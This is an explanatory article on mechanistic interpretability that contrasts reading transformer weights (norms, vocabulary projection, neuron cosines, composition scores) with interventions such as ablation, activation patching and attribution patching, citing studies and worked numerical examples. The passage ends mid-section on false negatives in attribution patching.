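# When Weight Magnitudes Mislead About a Component's Causal Influence

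## Two ways to judge a component's influence

A neural network consists of stored numbers, called parameters or weights, and fixed rules for combining them with an input. A large language model, which predicts the next word or word fragment (a token) of a text, has billions of these numbers. A training process adjusts them to improve the predictions. Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how such a network produces its output, and much of the work consists of finding which components matter. A component here is any part whose influence is being studied, such as a neuron, an attention head, a learned feature, or a single connection.

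One way to judge a component's influence is weight reading, in which an analyst inspects the parameters without running the model and looks at how large the component's weights are or how well they line up with the weights of other parts. The other is intervention, in which the analyst changes the component during a run, or edits it beforehand, and measures how the output changes. Components whose weights suggest a strong connection often do matter, but removing some components with large weights changes almost nothing, and some with small weights have large effects.

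Reading weights is an older practice than intervening on components. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces it to 1986, when David Rumelhart and his co-authors published the backpropagation training algorithm and then inspected their networks' weights and activations to see what rules training had produced. This worked because the networks were tiny. Interventions on single neurons and attention heads became common only between about 2017 and 2020, long after networks had grown too large to inspect by eye.

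### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way layers affect one another. Researchers say that a component "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it, and it does both by multiplying by stored matrices.

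Each layer has attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another, and it has two separable sets of weights. The query-key (QK) weights determine which positions the head reads from. They combine with the vectors at two positions to give a score for how much the later position should draw on the earlier one. The output-value (OV) weights determine what information the head copies from the earlier position and how it transforms that information.

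One piece of vocabulary causes trouble here. The "attention weights" of the literature are not parameters. They are the QK scores after a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive fractions adding up to one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them out as a function of the text at hand, with the learned matrices as only one ingredient. A different text gives different attention weights from the same parameters. They are activations, in other words, and studying an attention pattern is not weight reading. (They are also a shaky guide to influence on their own account, because they leave out the size of the vectors that the head moves.)

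The MLP consists of neurons and works on one position at a time. Each neuron has a read vector, w_in, which determines when it fires, and a write vector, w_out, which determines what effect firing has. The neuron takes the dot product of w_in with the residual stream, which is large when the two point the same way. It then applies a nonlinear function that maps most negative values to about zero. The result is a single number n, the neuron's activation, and the neuron adds n × w_out to the stream. Many recent models use gated neurons, which have two read vectors instead of one and are the subject of *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025).

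After the last layer, the model normalises the stream (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If we treat the rescaling factor as fixed, each logit is a sum with one term per component, because the stream is itself a sum.

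Loss measures how badly a prediction went. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 nats if it was 1/2, and 4.6 nats if it was 1/100. The difference between two tokens' logits is also in nats, because it equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

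### Three things called importance

With these parts in hand, it becomes clear that "important" has at least three meanings, and that people slide between them.

One way to judge a component's influence is to compute a number from its parameters, such as the norm (length) of a write vector or the cosine between a write vector and a token's column in the unembedding. This number depends only on the stored weights, so it stays the same whatever text the model processes.

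A component's influence can mean the size of its contribution on one input. Ferrando and colleagues give a neuron's contribution to the logit of a token t as n × (w_out · u_t), where n is the neuron's activation, w_out is its output weight vector, and u_t is the token's column in the unembedding matrix. The dot product uses only stored weights, but n also depends on the input text.

A component's influence can also mean the change in output when someone alters the component. For example, one can set n to zero and compare the logits or the loss with those of the unaltered model. The same test works on a single parameter. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) measures a weight's importance as the difference in average loss between two runs over the same texts, one with the model unchanged and one with that weight set to zero.

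The two ways of judging influence can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Two neurons in the last layer, A and B, both raise the logit of the same token. Per unit of activation, A's write vector adds 5 to that logit and B's adds 1, so A is five times as strong judged by weights alone. But A fires on one token in 10,000, with an activation of 2, while B fires on every second token, with an activation of 1. Averaged over a long text, A adds 5 × 2 × 0.0001 = 0.001 to the logit and B adds 0.5, so removing B shifts the logit five hundred times as much, on average, as removing A. On the rare tokens where A fires, however, it adds 10 and B adds at most 1, so which neuron matters more depends on the inputs.

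Strong neurons that seldom fire occur in real models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared copies of the same model trained from five different random starting points and looked for neurons that fire on the same inputs in every copy. In the medium-sized version, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed their threshold. These neurons typically had large weight norms and a strongly negative bias (a constant that the neuron adds before the nonlinear step), which makes them fire less often than their neighbours. Gurnee and colleagues nonetheless take the large norm as a sign of importance. The training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so one would expect a neuron to keep a large norm only if it lowers the loss by enough to offset the penalty. That seems a fair inference about the training data as a whole, but it doesn't show which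 texts the neuron helps with, and it can't replace removing the neuron and observing the effect.

A component's contribution to the logits on a given input also doesn't determine its effect on the loss, because the final softmax makes that effect depend on the other contributions to the logits. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the logit of the correct token. Removing the neuron raises the loss by 0.62 nats if the model gives that token a probability of 0.5, but by less than 0.0001 nats if the token's log-odds are 10.

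A component's weights can also suggest the wrong role. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four chat models of seven to nine billion parameters judge statements true or false. They used the weights alone to list neurons and similar units whose write vectors promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Then they replaced each unit's activation with its value on a matched statement with the opposite truth value. In each model, one or two units accounted for more than half of the model's total effect on the verdict. Some of the others had no measurable effect and some pushed against the correct verdict, although their write vectors had equally readable labels. The labels accurately described what each unit writes but did not show which units had most of the effect on the verdict.

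### Direct and total effect

Defining an intervention also requires specifying what the rest of the model does after the change. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) sets out the standard definitions. The total effect of changing a component's activation is the difference in the output after every later component recomputes from the altered stream. The direct effect is the difference when all other components keep the values they had before the change, so that only the straight path from the component to the output counts. The indirect effect is the influence that travels through later components.

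The direct effect is closer to weight reading than the total effect is. With the normalisation factor fixed, computing it takes one multiplication by the unembedding matrix, and no later layer has to run again. McGrath and colleagues compared the two effects in a seven-billion-parameter model of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, because later layers changed their own output, which compensated for part of the loss (self-repair). They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also damage whatever depends on it further on. The earliest layers showed the reverse pattern, with large total effects and almost no direct effect, because what they write reaches the output through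 other layers.

The two measures also differ for attention heads. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) compares direct and total effects for the 45 components of Chinchilla with the largest direct effect on the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. The total effects followed the direct ones "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had much lower total effects. One head in layer 24 had an outsized total effect, mostly through other heads that pick out the correct letter.

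*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons", whose write vectors overlap little with the unembedding of any token. That overlap understates their influence, which runs through the final normalisation: they change the overall scale of the stream, and with it how confident the prediction is. The test replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, first normally and then with the normalisation factor frozen. Freezing the factor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons but a substantial one for the six entropy neurons, where in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

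### Why full knowledge of the weights does not settle it

For some methods, this is the gap between correlation and causation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, separate observing from intervening with the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, an analyst may conclude that refusal can be decoded from that layer. The layer need not produce the refusal, since something earlier could cause both the activations and the refusal. If replacing those activations changes the refusal rate, then intervening on the layer affects refusal, at least under the conditions of the test.

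Weight reading fits awkwardly into this scheme. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, class the visualisation of weights as an observational method, which is fair in that the analyst leaves the model untouched. But a weight is a coefficient in the equation that generates the output, so unlike a correlation, it cannot arise spuriously from a hidden common cause. McGrath and colleagues point out that neural networks are very unlike the usual objects of causal research, since the researcher has the complete, exact causal model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, likewise grant that researchers already have every causal fact about such a model at the lowest level of description, but say that people cannot understand the facts in that form.

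Given an input, the weights determine every activation and the result of every intervention, so missing information cannot explain why weight readings and interventions disagree. Zeroing a neuron in an experiment is one way to compute such a result. A norm or a cosine takes little compute, but it reduces thousands of stored numbers to one. It leaves out the inputs, and therefore how often a component fires, how strongly, and what else is in the residual stream at that moment. It also leaves out the nonlinear steps: the neuron's activation function, the softmax inside attention, the normalisation, and the final softmax.

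The effect of nonlinear steps is easiest to see in models that have few of them. Elhage and colleagues analysed very small transformers with attention heads and no MLPs, and set normalisation aside. If one records the attention patterns on one run and holds them fixed on the next, the logits become a linear function of the tokens, and multiplying the weight matrices together gives the exact effect of each token along each path. The attention patterns, which depend on the text, are the only information needed beyond the weights to calculate these effects. Even so, Elhage and colleagues warn against reading single entries in isolation, because a head may have a weight of zero for some task when another head already performs it. There are also too many entries to read individually. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the expanded output-value matrix of one head has some 2.5 billion, so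 they searched it for the largest ones.

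## Judging components from their parameters

One way to interpret weights is to search a multiplied-out matrix for its largest entries. Like the other methods, it computes a number or a ranked list of tokens from stored vectors or matrices, and the analyst uses the result to infer what a component does or how much it matters. The arithmetic is rarely disputed, but the evidence for the inference varies widely between methods.

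### Norms

The simplest measure is a norm. The norm of a neuron's write vector, w_out, measures how much the neuron changes the residual stream per unit of activation. The norm of its read vector, w_in, measures how steeply the activation can rise with the input. For an attention head, analysts take the norm of the output-value or query-key matrix.

A head's norm is evidence only of its capacity. A head with a high norm may amplify directions that are irrelevant to the task, according to Mechanistic Validity's *B05 — Norm Trajectory*, which documents a software test comparing the norms of heads inside and outside a known circuit.

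A single norm is also partly arbitrary. Take a neuron with the ReLU activation function, which passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If we double its read vector and bias and halve its write vector, it computes exactly the same function as before, so only the product of the two norms has a fixed meaning. (Weight decay pushes the two norms towards each other, which makes this less of a problem in practice.)

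### Projecting a write vector onto the vocabulary

Analysts can't infer what a component does from its norm, so they most commonly use vocabulary projection. They multiply w_out by the unembedding matrix, usually after applying the final normalisation, to get one score per token. They read the highest-scoring tokens as those the neuron promotes when it fires and the lowest-scoring as those it suppresses. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the technique in 2020 as the "logit lens", for inspecting the residual stream, and other researchers later applied it to weights.

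The scores capture only the direct effect, per unit of activation, and so leave out whatever the component does through later layers.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared labels from projections with labels from an intervention. They studied MLP neurons and the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands of learned ones. For the weight-based label, they had a language model describe the 50 tokens that scored highest and the 50 that scored lowest in the projection. For the intervention-based label, they forced the feature to a high activation on 32 random snippets of text and had the same language model describe the tokens whose logits moved most. They also produced a third label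 in the usual way, from the texts that activate the feature most strongly.

The test of these labels was also an intervention. The model wrote one set of texts with the feature forced on and one with each of two other features forced on. A judge model then chose which of the three sets matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For residual-stream features of Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, the judge was right 56.5% of the time with labels from weights, 54.9% with labels from the intervention and 49.2% with labels from activating texts. The first two scores are within each other's margin of error, so on this test one matrix multiplication did about as well as steering the model and observing its output.

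That is a good but narrow result for weight reading. Forcing a feature on at every position shows what its write vector does at high strength, but not how often or how strongly the feature fires on ordinary text. The 56.5% is also not that far above the one third expected from guessing. If the judge guessed whenever a label was uninformative, only about 35% of the labels were informative.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a similar share with a more direct test. For 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, they took the feature's top 20 projected tokens, strongly amplified the feature on a neutral opening ("In my experience,") and measured whether the best-ranked of those tokens became more probable. Scores were close to zero in the first half of the layers and rose substantially only in the last third. A cut-off of 0.01, on a scale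 where 1 would mean that a projected token was nearly certain, removed about 60% of all features.

In one of their examples, a feature in layer 8 projects onto variants of the word "primary" and activates on that word. Amplifying it barely changed the probability of "primary" (its score was 0.000005). At high strength, the model repeatedly wrote "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The projection was accurate about what the feature detects, but an analyst would have been wrong to read it as a list of tokens the feature promotes. By contrast, a feature in layer 22 that projects onto "hair" scored 0.81, and steering with it produced sentences about hair.

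A single neutral prompt will miss features that promote their tokens only in the right context, so 60% probably overstates the failure rate somewhat. But the trend with depth matches what Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, and vocabulary projection seems to predict effects on the output reasonably well in late layers and poorly in early ones. Some papers that print such token lists now include this caveat. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes its projections as an interpretable view of a direction, not a direct measurement of changes in token probability.

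### Separating the concepts mixed in one neuron

A second problem with projection is that many neurons serve several unrelated concepts, so their top tokens are a jumble. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) try to separate these concepts with ROTATE, a method that doesn't run the model.

ROTATE relies on kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. To compute it, one converts each token's score to standard deviations from the mean, averages the fourth powers and subtracts 3. A bell curve gives 0, and a vector that strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest gives a large value. Among neurons that earlier work had tied to a single concept in two seven-billion-parameter models, the median neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in one model and 95% in the other.

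Starting from a neuron's weight vector w, the method searches for a vector v of the same length that minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's projection) + 1 − cos(w, v).

The first term rewards a projection concentrated on few tokens, and the second keeps v close to w. The result is a "vocabulary channel". The method then masks the tokens responsible for the high kurtosis so that the next search has to find a different one, and repeats this 50 times per vector.

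Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model described each channel, then wrote some sentences that matched the description and some that did not. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, meaning the neuron fired more strongly on the matching sentences. Descriptions based on sparse-autoencoder features passed 33% to 49% of the time, and random ones 17% to 25%. The test runs the model without changing anything in it. Although the decomposition needs no data, the descriptions were based partly on texts that activate the channel.

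They also removed a channel from the neuron's gate vector, one of its two read vectors, and measured the neuron's activation on the texts most aligned with that channel. Activation fell towards zero on those texts and barely changed on texts aligned with other channels. Some of this fall is expected from the method, because they assigned each text to the channel with the largest dot product, but the stability on other texts is a real finding. In a separate test, they removed a channel from the write vector, inserted that vector into a prompt as if it were a word, and had the model spell out its content. The channel's tokens became 87% to 90% rarer, while removing a different channel made them 14% to 24% more common.

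Both experiments intervene on weights, but the first measures the neuron's own activation and the second decodes its write vector in isolation. Neither measures how much the neuron, or any of its channels, changes the model's predictions on ordinary text.

The paper's most informative result is the comparison with plain projection. On 20 gate vectors from Gemma, taking the top 50 tokens of the raw projection as the first channel, the next 50 as the second and so on gave a pass rate of 10%, against 46% to 47% for ROTATE on the same layers. About 97% of the tokens that define ROTATE's channels fall outside the raw projection's top 200, and the median rank is 122,302 out of 256,000, roughly the middle of the vocabulary. This could mean that the method finds concepts that plain projection misses, or that a search with so much freedom will find tidy token lists in any vector. The tests on real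 activations favour the first reading, though between 29% and 54% of channels still failed them.

ROTATE can find only structure that lines up with the vocabulary. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot find the entropy neurons described in the previous section, which work through the final normalisation.

### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

A different reading ignores the vocabulary and compares a neuron's own vectors with each other. Sebastian Gerstner and Hinrich Schütze do this for gated neurons in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. The activation of such a neuron is

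n = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x).

Here x is the normalised residual stream, and Swish is a smooth variant of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for mildly negative inputs. The activation can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add w_out to the stream or subtract it.

Gerstner and Schütze classify neurons by two of the three cosines between these vectors, the cosine of w_in with w_out and the absolute cosine of w_gate with w_out. A threshold of 0.5 gives six classes. They use the absolute value for the second cosine because flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out reverses its sign without changing the neuron's behaviour. The third cosine, between w_in and w_gate, marks a neuron as typical or atypical of its class.

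| cos(w_in, w_out) | w_gate aligned with w_out | w_gate not aligned with w_out |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment: adds more of the direction it detects | Conditional enrichment: strengthens the w_in direction if the gate's direction is present |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion: removes the direction it detects | Conditional depletion: weakens the w_in direction if the gate's direction is present |
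| In between | Proportional change: writes along the gate's direction, with size and sign depending on w_in | Orthogonal output: writes a direction it does not detect |

Researchers classified every MLP neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In Llama-3.2-3B, which they treat as representative, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction that the neurons themselves detect, and in layers 7 to 11 as many as half do. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the median cosine between w_in and w_out is positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the final layers. Chance cannot explain this, because two random vectors in a space of about 3,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

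So the geometry is real and consistent across models, but what it means for behaviour is less certain. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons add related concepts to a representation (Dublin when the residual stream contains Ireland) and that depletion neurons remove what isn't needed for the next prediction. They did not test this with ablations, which they list as future work. Instead, they studied six neurons in OLMo-7B, one per class, and compared each neuron's weights with the texts that activate it most. They picked neurons they expected to be interpretable, all from the last layers, and concede that critics could call this cherry-picking.

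By its cosines, one of the six is a depletion neuron for the word "again", but in some contexts it strengthens "again" instead of weakening it. This happens on tokens such as "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation and already weakly present in the stream. On these tokens, the gate falls in the range where Swish is slightly negative, which reverses the sign of the product.

### Virtual weights between components

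Cosines between a neuron's own weight vectors don't measure its connections to other components. A transformer doesn't store these connections as single numbers, but an analyst can compute them. Suppose one component writes the vector w_out and a later one reads with the vector r. Along the direct path between them, the first contributes n × (w_out · r) to the second, where n is the first component's activation. The dot product, called the virtual weight, depends only on parameters, so one can list every connection in the model without running it.

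The list is long and noisy, however, partly because of interference weights, connections that exist only because many features share few dimensions. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, therefore keep only extreme values. Their method, WeightLens, describes the features of transcoders, which are trained substitutes for MLP layers built from sparse, more interpretable features. It has three steps:

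1. Compare the feature's read vector with the initial vector of every token, and keep tokens whose score is an outlier (a threshold of 4 or 4.5 standard deviations, depending on the model).
2. Find earlier features whose virtual weight to this one is an outlier (3 standard deviations), and inherit the tokens already listed for them.
3. Run the model on each candidate token alone, and keep only the tokens that activate the feature.

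Because of the third step, WeightLens doesn't rely on weights alone, although it alters nothing in the model. A feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B shows why the step is necessary. The feature fires on variants of "all", but comparing its read vector directly with the vocabulary gives "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente" as the best matches, and none of these tokens activates it. It fires on "all" largely because of a very strong virtual weight from a feature in layer 18 whose own read vector does match "all", so following that weight gives the right answer.

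At least one token survived the check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The rest mostly depend on context, so no fixed list of tokens describes them. In ten layers of Gemma, Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared WeightLens descriptions with two sets of descriptions based on activating texts. WeightLens scored higher in every layer on clarity (0.80 against 0.58 and 0.62 in layer 18, for example), which measures whether sentences written from the description activate the feature. It scored lower in every layer on purity, which measures whether the feature fires only on what the description covers. The token lists are accurate but miss part of what the feature responds to.

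Only one of their measures was an intervention. It scaled a feature up and down or removed it, and a judge model checked whether the described concept became more or less frequent in the output. WeightLens scored between 0.01 and 0.14 out of 1. Descriptions based on activating texts did no better, so reading weights can't explain the low scores. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute them to redundancy, since changing one transcoder feature rarely changes the output much. The evidence for WeightLens is therefore almost entirely about what activates a feature rather than how the feature influences the output.

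### How strongly one attention head feeds another

For attention heads, the analogue of a virtual weight is the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced. For an earlier head with matrix W₁ and a later one with matrix W₂, it is

‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high if the later head reads from the directions the earlier one writes to. W₁ is always the earlier head's output-value matrix. As *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) sets out, W₂ is the later head's query-key matrix if the question is whether the earlier head affects its keys, the transpose of that matrix for its queries, and its output-value matrix for its values.

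The score was informative on small models but largely failed on GPT-2 Small. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) applied it to heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact, and found that these heads did not reliably score higher than random ones.

A dedicated channel between two attention heads can barely register in their composition score, which is computed from their weights. GPT-2 Small has a 768-dimensional residual stream, and each head reads and writes 64 dimensions. In an idealised case where two heads use all 64 dimensions equally and their directions are unrelated, the score is about 0.036. If one of the earlier head's 64 write directions instead matches the later head's read space perfectly, as it would in a dedicated channel, the score rises only to 0.039, an increase that is easy to miss among the differences between heads.

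Merullo and colleagues therefore split each matrix using the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece reads from one direction, writes to one direction and has a strength, called its singular value. In the idealised example, the matching piece would score 0.125 and the others would stay near 0.036. Real heads behaved similarly. One piece of a head in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above that head's average for its connection to a particular head in layer 9.

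The researchers tested these pieces by editing the weights. The heads they studied help the model complete sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives something to someone. "Inhibition" heads make a later "mover" head attend less to John, so that it copies Mary. Setting the singular value of the top-scoring piece to zero usually cut the mover head's preference for Mary by 7% to 14%, though for one of the four inhibition heads it had little effect. This intervention showed that the researchers had used the weights to correctly predict which piece to remove. But they already knew from earlier interventions which heads to look at, and they found no comparable channel for connections that work through the later head's keys.

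Singular vectors also show how an attention head's effect depends on its input. According to *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), information passes between two tokens only if they activate a matching pair of singular vectors in the query-key matrix and one in the output-value matrix, all with large enough singular values. The weights can show that such a channel exists, but whether it carries information in a given text depends on the vectors at the two positions.

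### The case for reading weights

The strongest practical argument for reading weights is coverage. An intervention can reveal only what its prompts trigger, and a search for activating texts is limited to the texts it covers. In some of Gemma-2's sparse autoencoders, up to 29% of features never fired on the reference dataset, and researchers call such features dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 of them and built prompts from their projected tokens and from the tokens that steering promoted. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9.1% of the MLP features. In most successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. The features that fired were not dead, and the dataset had missed them, though the result can't be credited to weight reading alone because steering supplied some of the tokens.

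Reading a neuron's weights also avoids favouring extreme cases, whereas descriptions based on activating texts usually draw on the few texts that activate the neuron most. Avrahamy and colleagues had a judge compare neuron descriptions on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation. Descriptions built from ROTATE's channels won 63% to 69% of comparisons against a strong activation-based method. On the highest-ranked texts, the ROTATE descriptions roughly tied with a baseline that combined activating texts and projected tokens.

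Saving compute is a limited argument for judging components from their parameters, because some methods need a lot of it. A projection takes one matrix multiplication, but ROTATE needs about 3.8 hours on a high-end GPU for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, though that time does not grow with the amount of text one wants to cover.

Finally, reading a component's weights gives one description for all contexts. This helps when a sample of texts might miss some of the component's uses. ROTATE's channels for one neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it show that the neuron promotes words such as "negative" and "positive" when its activation is positive, and words such as "until" and "wasn't" when its activation is negative. A search for the highest activations alone would have found only the first use. However, having one description for all contexts is a drawback when studying what a component does on a particular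 text. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) reports that the singular vectors relevant to a task change with the input, whereas a composition score is the same for every input.

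## Measuring influence by ablation, patching and attribution patching

Ablation and activation patching both replace a component's activation during a run and let the later layers recompute, so they measure the component's total effect. They differ in the replacement value.

### Ablation

Ablation overwrites an activation to remove the information it held about the text. A researcher measures the resulting change in a metric, such as the loss or the correct token's logit, and averages that change over many texts.

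Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resample ablation sets it to its value on some other text. The results can differ a lot. Suppose a last-layer neuron adds 1 to the logit of the correct token per unit of activation, and its activation is 5 on the current text, 4 on average, and 6 on the text used for resampling. Zero ablation lowers the logit by 5, mean ablation lowers it by 1, and resample ablation raises it by 1. Most of what zero ablation removes here is a contribution the neuron makes to nearly every text, so it is a poor measure of what the neuron does for this text in particular.

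Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for an activation, so replacing it with the mean is slightly more principled. They prefer using real activations from another text over both options, partly because these tend to keep the model closer to states it reaches in normal use.

### Activation patching

Ablation doesn't show which information in an activation the model used. On the prompt "The Colosseum is in", an MLP's output may carry the information that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence is about a location, and ablating the output disturbs all three. Activation patching instead replaces the output with its value on a second prompt that differs in one chosen respect. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the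 sentence changes the language.

A pair of prompts from Neel Nanda's *Attribution Patching* illustrates the procedure. The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

1. Clean run: the researcher runs "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and records every activation. The right answer is Mary, and the metric is, say, +3.
2. Second run: the researcher runs the same sentence with "Mary gave the bag to" at the end. The right answer is now John, and the metric is −3.
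3. Swap: the researcher runs the clean prompt again but overwrites the output of one attention head with its value from the second run. All later layers recompute.
4. Metric: the patched run gives +1.8. The head's effect is 1.8 − 3 = −1.2, which is a fifth of the gap of 6 between the two prompts.
5. The researcher repeats steps 3 and 4 for every other component of interest.

According to Nanda, 3 is a realistic size for GPT-2 Small. The other figures are invented. A single pair can mislead because about 1 unit of the metric in that model comes from a constant bias toward "John", the more common name. Averaging over pairs with the names swapped cancels this bias.

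In symbols, if a is the component's activation on the clean prompt and a′ its activation on the second one, the effect is

M(clean run with a replaced by a′) − M(clean run),

where M is the metric. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, average this over many prompt pairs and take the absolute value as the component's contribution.

The difference of two logits is a popular metric because it cancels any effect that raises both names' logits equally, such as that of a component that only detects that a name should come next. It is also close to a sum of the components' contributions, whereas a probability is not. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. But a logit difference can also increase because the patch lowered the wrong answer's logit rather than raising the right one's,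 so they advise checking the two logits separately.

The choice of second prompt limits which components patching can detect. If a researcher patches between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", the components that track which politician is named will show an effect. A component that signals that the answer should be a country has the same activation on both prompts, so swapping it changes nothing, even if the model depends on it heavily.

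### Patching in opposite directions

The steps above put a value from the second prompt into the clean run, which researchers call noising. This tests whether the clean activation was necessary for the right answer. Denoising puts a clean activation into a run on the second prompt and tests whether that activation alone is sufficient to restore the clean answer. The two effects often aren't equal and opposite.

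Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with two logic gates. In an AND gate, the output needs both A and B. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, so denoising finds neither. In an OR gate, either A or B is enough. Corrupting A alone does nothing because B is still intact, so noising finds neither. Restoring either one brings the behaviour back, so denoising finds both. In a transformer, the first case arises when one head depends on another, and the second when a model has redundant heads.

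Denoising can also make a late component look like the whole mechanism. In another of their examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron fires on the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both input words, but denoising one component at a time identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already includes the head's contribution.

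So a component can have no effect in one direction and a large effect in the other, even though its weights are the same. Any comparison of weights with "measured influence" has to specify the direction as well as the prompts.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Kramár and colleagues calculate that the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla has 2.7 billion components on a 1,024-token prompt if each neuron at each token position counts separately. Patching edges is even more demanding. An edge connects one component to a later one, and patching it changes the first component's output only in the input to the second. Even GPT-2 Small has around 10,000 edges between its heads, MLPs and residual stream, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026).

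Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from gradients. Treat the metric M as a function of one component's activation and hold everything else about the input fixed. Changing the activation from a to a′ then changes the metric by

M(a′) − M(a) = (a′ − a) · ∇M(a) + terms in the square and higher powers of (a′ − a).

The gradient ∇M(a) gives the rate at which the metric changes as the activation moves away from its clean value. Dropping the higher terms leaves the estimate: the patched activation minus the clean activation, times the gradient of the metric. In the example, suppose we summarise the head's output as a single number, 4 on the clean prompt and 1 on the second, and that the gradient on the clean run is 0.5. The estimate is (1 − 4) × 0.5 = −1.5, against a measured effect of −1.2. (For denoising, which is what Nanda originally estimated, the gradient comes from the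 run on the second prompt instead.)

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives the gradient for every activation in a single backward pass. Attribution patching therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. Activation patching needs 120,000 forward passes to test every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, while attribution patching needs the equivalent of about four, making it about 30,000 times faster.

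Unlike a norm or cosine of the weights, the estimate reflects which gates are open on a given text, because the gradient depends on that text. But it uses only each gate's slope at its current input, so it can't show what would happen if a patch moved that input far away. Suppose a later ReLU neuron receives an input of −1 on the clean run, so it is off and its slope is zero. Patching an earlier component would raise that input by 3, to 2, and switch the neuron on. Activation patching measures the resulting effect, but attribution patching multiplies 3 by a slope of zero and gives an estimate of zero along this route. With the smoother activation functions of recent models, the slope in this region is usually small rather than exactly zero, but the estimate can still be badly wrong for the same reason.

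Some metrics make every attribution patching estimate zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) gives the example of KL divergence, which measures how far the altered model's output distribution is from the original one. KL divergence is never negative and is zero for the unaltered model, so the unaltered model is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. The paper uses task-specific metrics instead.

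### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that attribution patching wrongly ranks as unimportant. These false negatives are worse than false positives, because researchers normally check the top-ranked components with real patches and find the false positives that way. The team found two common causes of false negatives.

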